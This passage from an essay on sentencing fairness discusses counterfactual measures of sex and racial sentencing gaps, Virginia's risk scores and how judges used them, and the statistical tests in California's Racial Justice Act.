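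The women would have received 15 months more, and the men 25 months less. If the recorded characteristics capture every relevant difference, these figures are the values of ζ for each group's treatment after arrest. With a fairness threshold of 20 months, the system would pass for women and fail for men. The two effects are almost the same in percentage terms (61% and 64%) because men's sentences are longer.

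Like Rehavi and Starr, Starr excludes any effect of sex before arrest. The sample also leaves out people who avoided charges or conviction. Starr found that women were slightly more likely to avoid them, so the figures probably understate the difference a little.

When Starr controlled for the final offence level under the guidelines instead of the arrest offence, as many earlier studies had done, the estimated gap for women fell by 63%. In cases not involving drugs, the judge's final decision accounted for 27% of the unexplained gap. Another 60% arose earlier, when the court settled the facts that determine the guideline range, such as whether the defendant had played a major or minor role. The initial charges and later bargaining over them accounted for the rest.

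This difference was larger for single parents (67%) than for people without children (52%), which suggests that prosecutors or judges were trying to keep mothers with their children. People may accept that reason, but it doesn't explain why the courts treated childless women so much more leniently than comparable men.

### Risk scores in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for nonviolent offenders. It predicts whether someone convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offence will commit another felony, by adding up points for characteristics such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. For people below a cutoff, it recommends probation or a shorter sentence than the guidelines otherwise suggest, but the judge can ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how the score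 changed sentences.

The score does not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to count as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Employment and earlier imprisonment were among the main reasons.

The scores influenced judges' decisions somewhat. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above the cutoff with defendants just below it, who should otherwise be similar. Those just above were six percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges followed the recommendation for leniency in only 44% of the cases that received one.

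To find the effect on the racial gap, Stevenson and Doleac took three differences:

1. Compare Black and white defendants' sentences, adjusted for the recommended sentence and other characteristics.
2. Calculate how that gap changed after Virginia introduced the score, among defendants who were eligible for it.
3. Subtract the change in the gap among defendants who were not eligible.

Statewide, Black defendants' sentences did not change detectably relative to white defendants', although the analysis could not rule out a 12% increase. In the appendix, estimates using two, six and seven years of data range from a 3% decrease to a 6% increase, and none is statistically significant. The racial gap did widen in the courts where the low-risk label seemed to influence judges most. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges were also less lenient towards them than towards white defendants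 with the same score.

The counterfactual in this study is Virginia without risk scores, with every defendant's race unchanged, so the study doesn't estimate ζ. It does approximate how much the score changed ζ, as a percentage of the sentence, if any other influences on the gap changed equally for eligible and ineligible defendants. Confounding that stays constant cancels out in the subtraction, an advantage over comparing Black and white defendants at one time.

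### Fair scores and fair sentences

Suppose half the defendants in each group are low risk, the score identifies them correctly, and nobody's score would change if they belonged to the other group. High-risk defendants all get 20 months. Judges give probation to 60% of the low-risk defendants in group 1 but only 40% of those in group 2, and the others get 20 months. The averages are

group 1: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 14 months

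group 2: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 16 months

ζ for the score is zero, but ζ for group 2's sentences is −2 months. An audit of the score alone would miss this. The opposite is also possible: an unfair score does no harm if judges ignore it, and it could even narrow the gap if their own guesses about risk were more biased.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders illustrates how hard such effects are to predict. A high score raised the top of the recommended range and no score lowered it, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% compared with those for other crimes after the state introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover for leniency.

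Rho and colleagues' results for COMPAS have the same limitation, because they concern scores and not months in prison. An audit of a language model that recommends prison sentences would also have this limitation. Researchers could change the name in a case file and measure ζ for the recommendation, as others have done for salary advice. To learn about prison time, they would also have to study how judges use the recommendations, for instance by giving randomly selected courts access to them.

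Predictions can also affect the outcomes that researchers use to check them. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, describe people who would reoffend only if they went to prison. If an algorithm labels them high risk and the judge imprisons them, they reoffend, and the label looks correct. A fairness test that considers only people who did not reoffend would leave them out. Blandin and Kash use a counterfactual that changes the judge's decision rather than the person's race. Their test would include everyone who would not have reoffended if free, and compare how often such people in each group avoid prison.

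### California's Racial Justice Act

According to Sutton (2025), in *Data, Disparities, and Discrimination*, the US Supreme Court effectively closed the courts to statistical claims of racial bias in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). California's Racial Justice Act, in force since January 2021, allows defendants to bring such claims in the state's courts without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

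The Act has separate tests for charges and sentences, and each has two parts. Under the charging test, a defendant must have faced a more serious charge or conviction than similarly situated people of other races who engaged in similar conduct. The county's prosecutors must also have sought or obtained more serious convictions more often against people of the defendant's race. The sentencing test, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, compares the defendant's sentence with those of similarly situated people convicted of the same offence, and also requires a wider pattern of disparity.

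The charging test originally referred to people who "commit similar offenses". FDAP's *Impact of AB 256 Racial Justice Act for All on the RJA* (2022) shows that an amendment passed in 2022 changed this to people who "have engaged in similar conduct". This is an improvement, because the offence on someone's record may result from a prosecutor's choice. The sentencing test still holds the offence of conviction fixed. In the example where prosecutors bring the more serious charge against 20% of group 2 and 10% of group 1, a defendant from group 2 would lose under the sentencing test but might win under the charging test.

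In *Mosby v. Superior Court*, California's Court of Appeal held that statistics showing a racial disparity, combined with examples of similar defendants of other races who had faced lesser charges, were enough to get a defendant past the first stage of a claim, Ankney reports in *California Court of Appeal*. In a brief to the same court, the Fred T. Korematsu Center and others argued that statistics alone should be enough to get a hearing. They cited a regression analysis in which Black defendants were 2.98 times as likely as similarly situated white defendants to face "special circumstances", which can make a murder punishable by death or life without parole. That figure compares how often prosecutors bring the charge, and it cannot be converted to months without assigning a length to life sentences and a value to executions.

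Under the Act, how often a disparity occurs also matters, whereas ζ measures its average size. Suppose one county gives 60% of its Black defendants one extra month, and another gives 5% of them five extra years. Lengthened sentences are more frequent in the first county, but ζ is −0.6 months there and −3 months in the second. ζ also can't identify which defendants were disadvantaged. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring a comparison for the individual defendant as well as a pattern in the county.

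Sutton points to the difficulty of deciding who is "similarly situated". This choice determines what the comparison holds fixed, and it changes the estimate in Rehavi and Starr's federal figures. The racial difference is 14.5 months among men with the same arrest offence and type of case, but 9.6 months among those who also have similar criminal records. The second estimate excludes any racial bias in how the men acquired those records.
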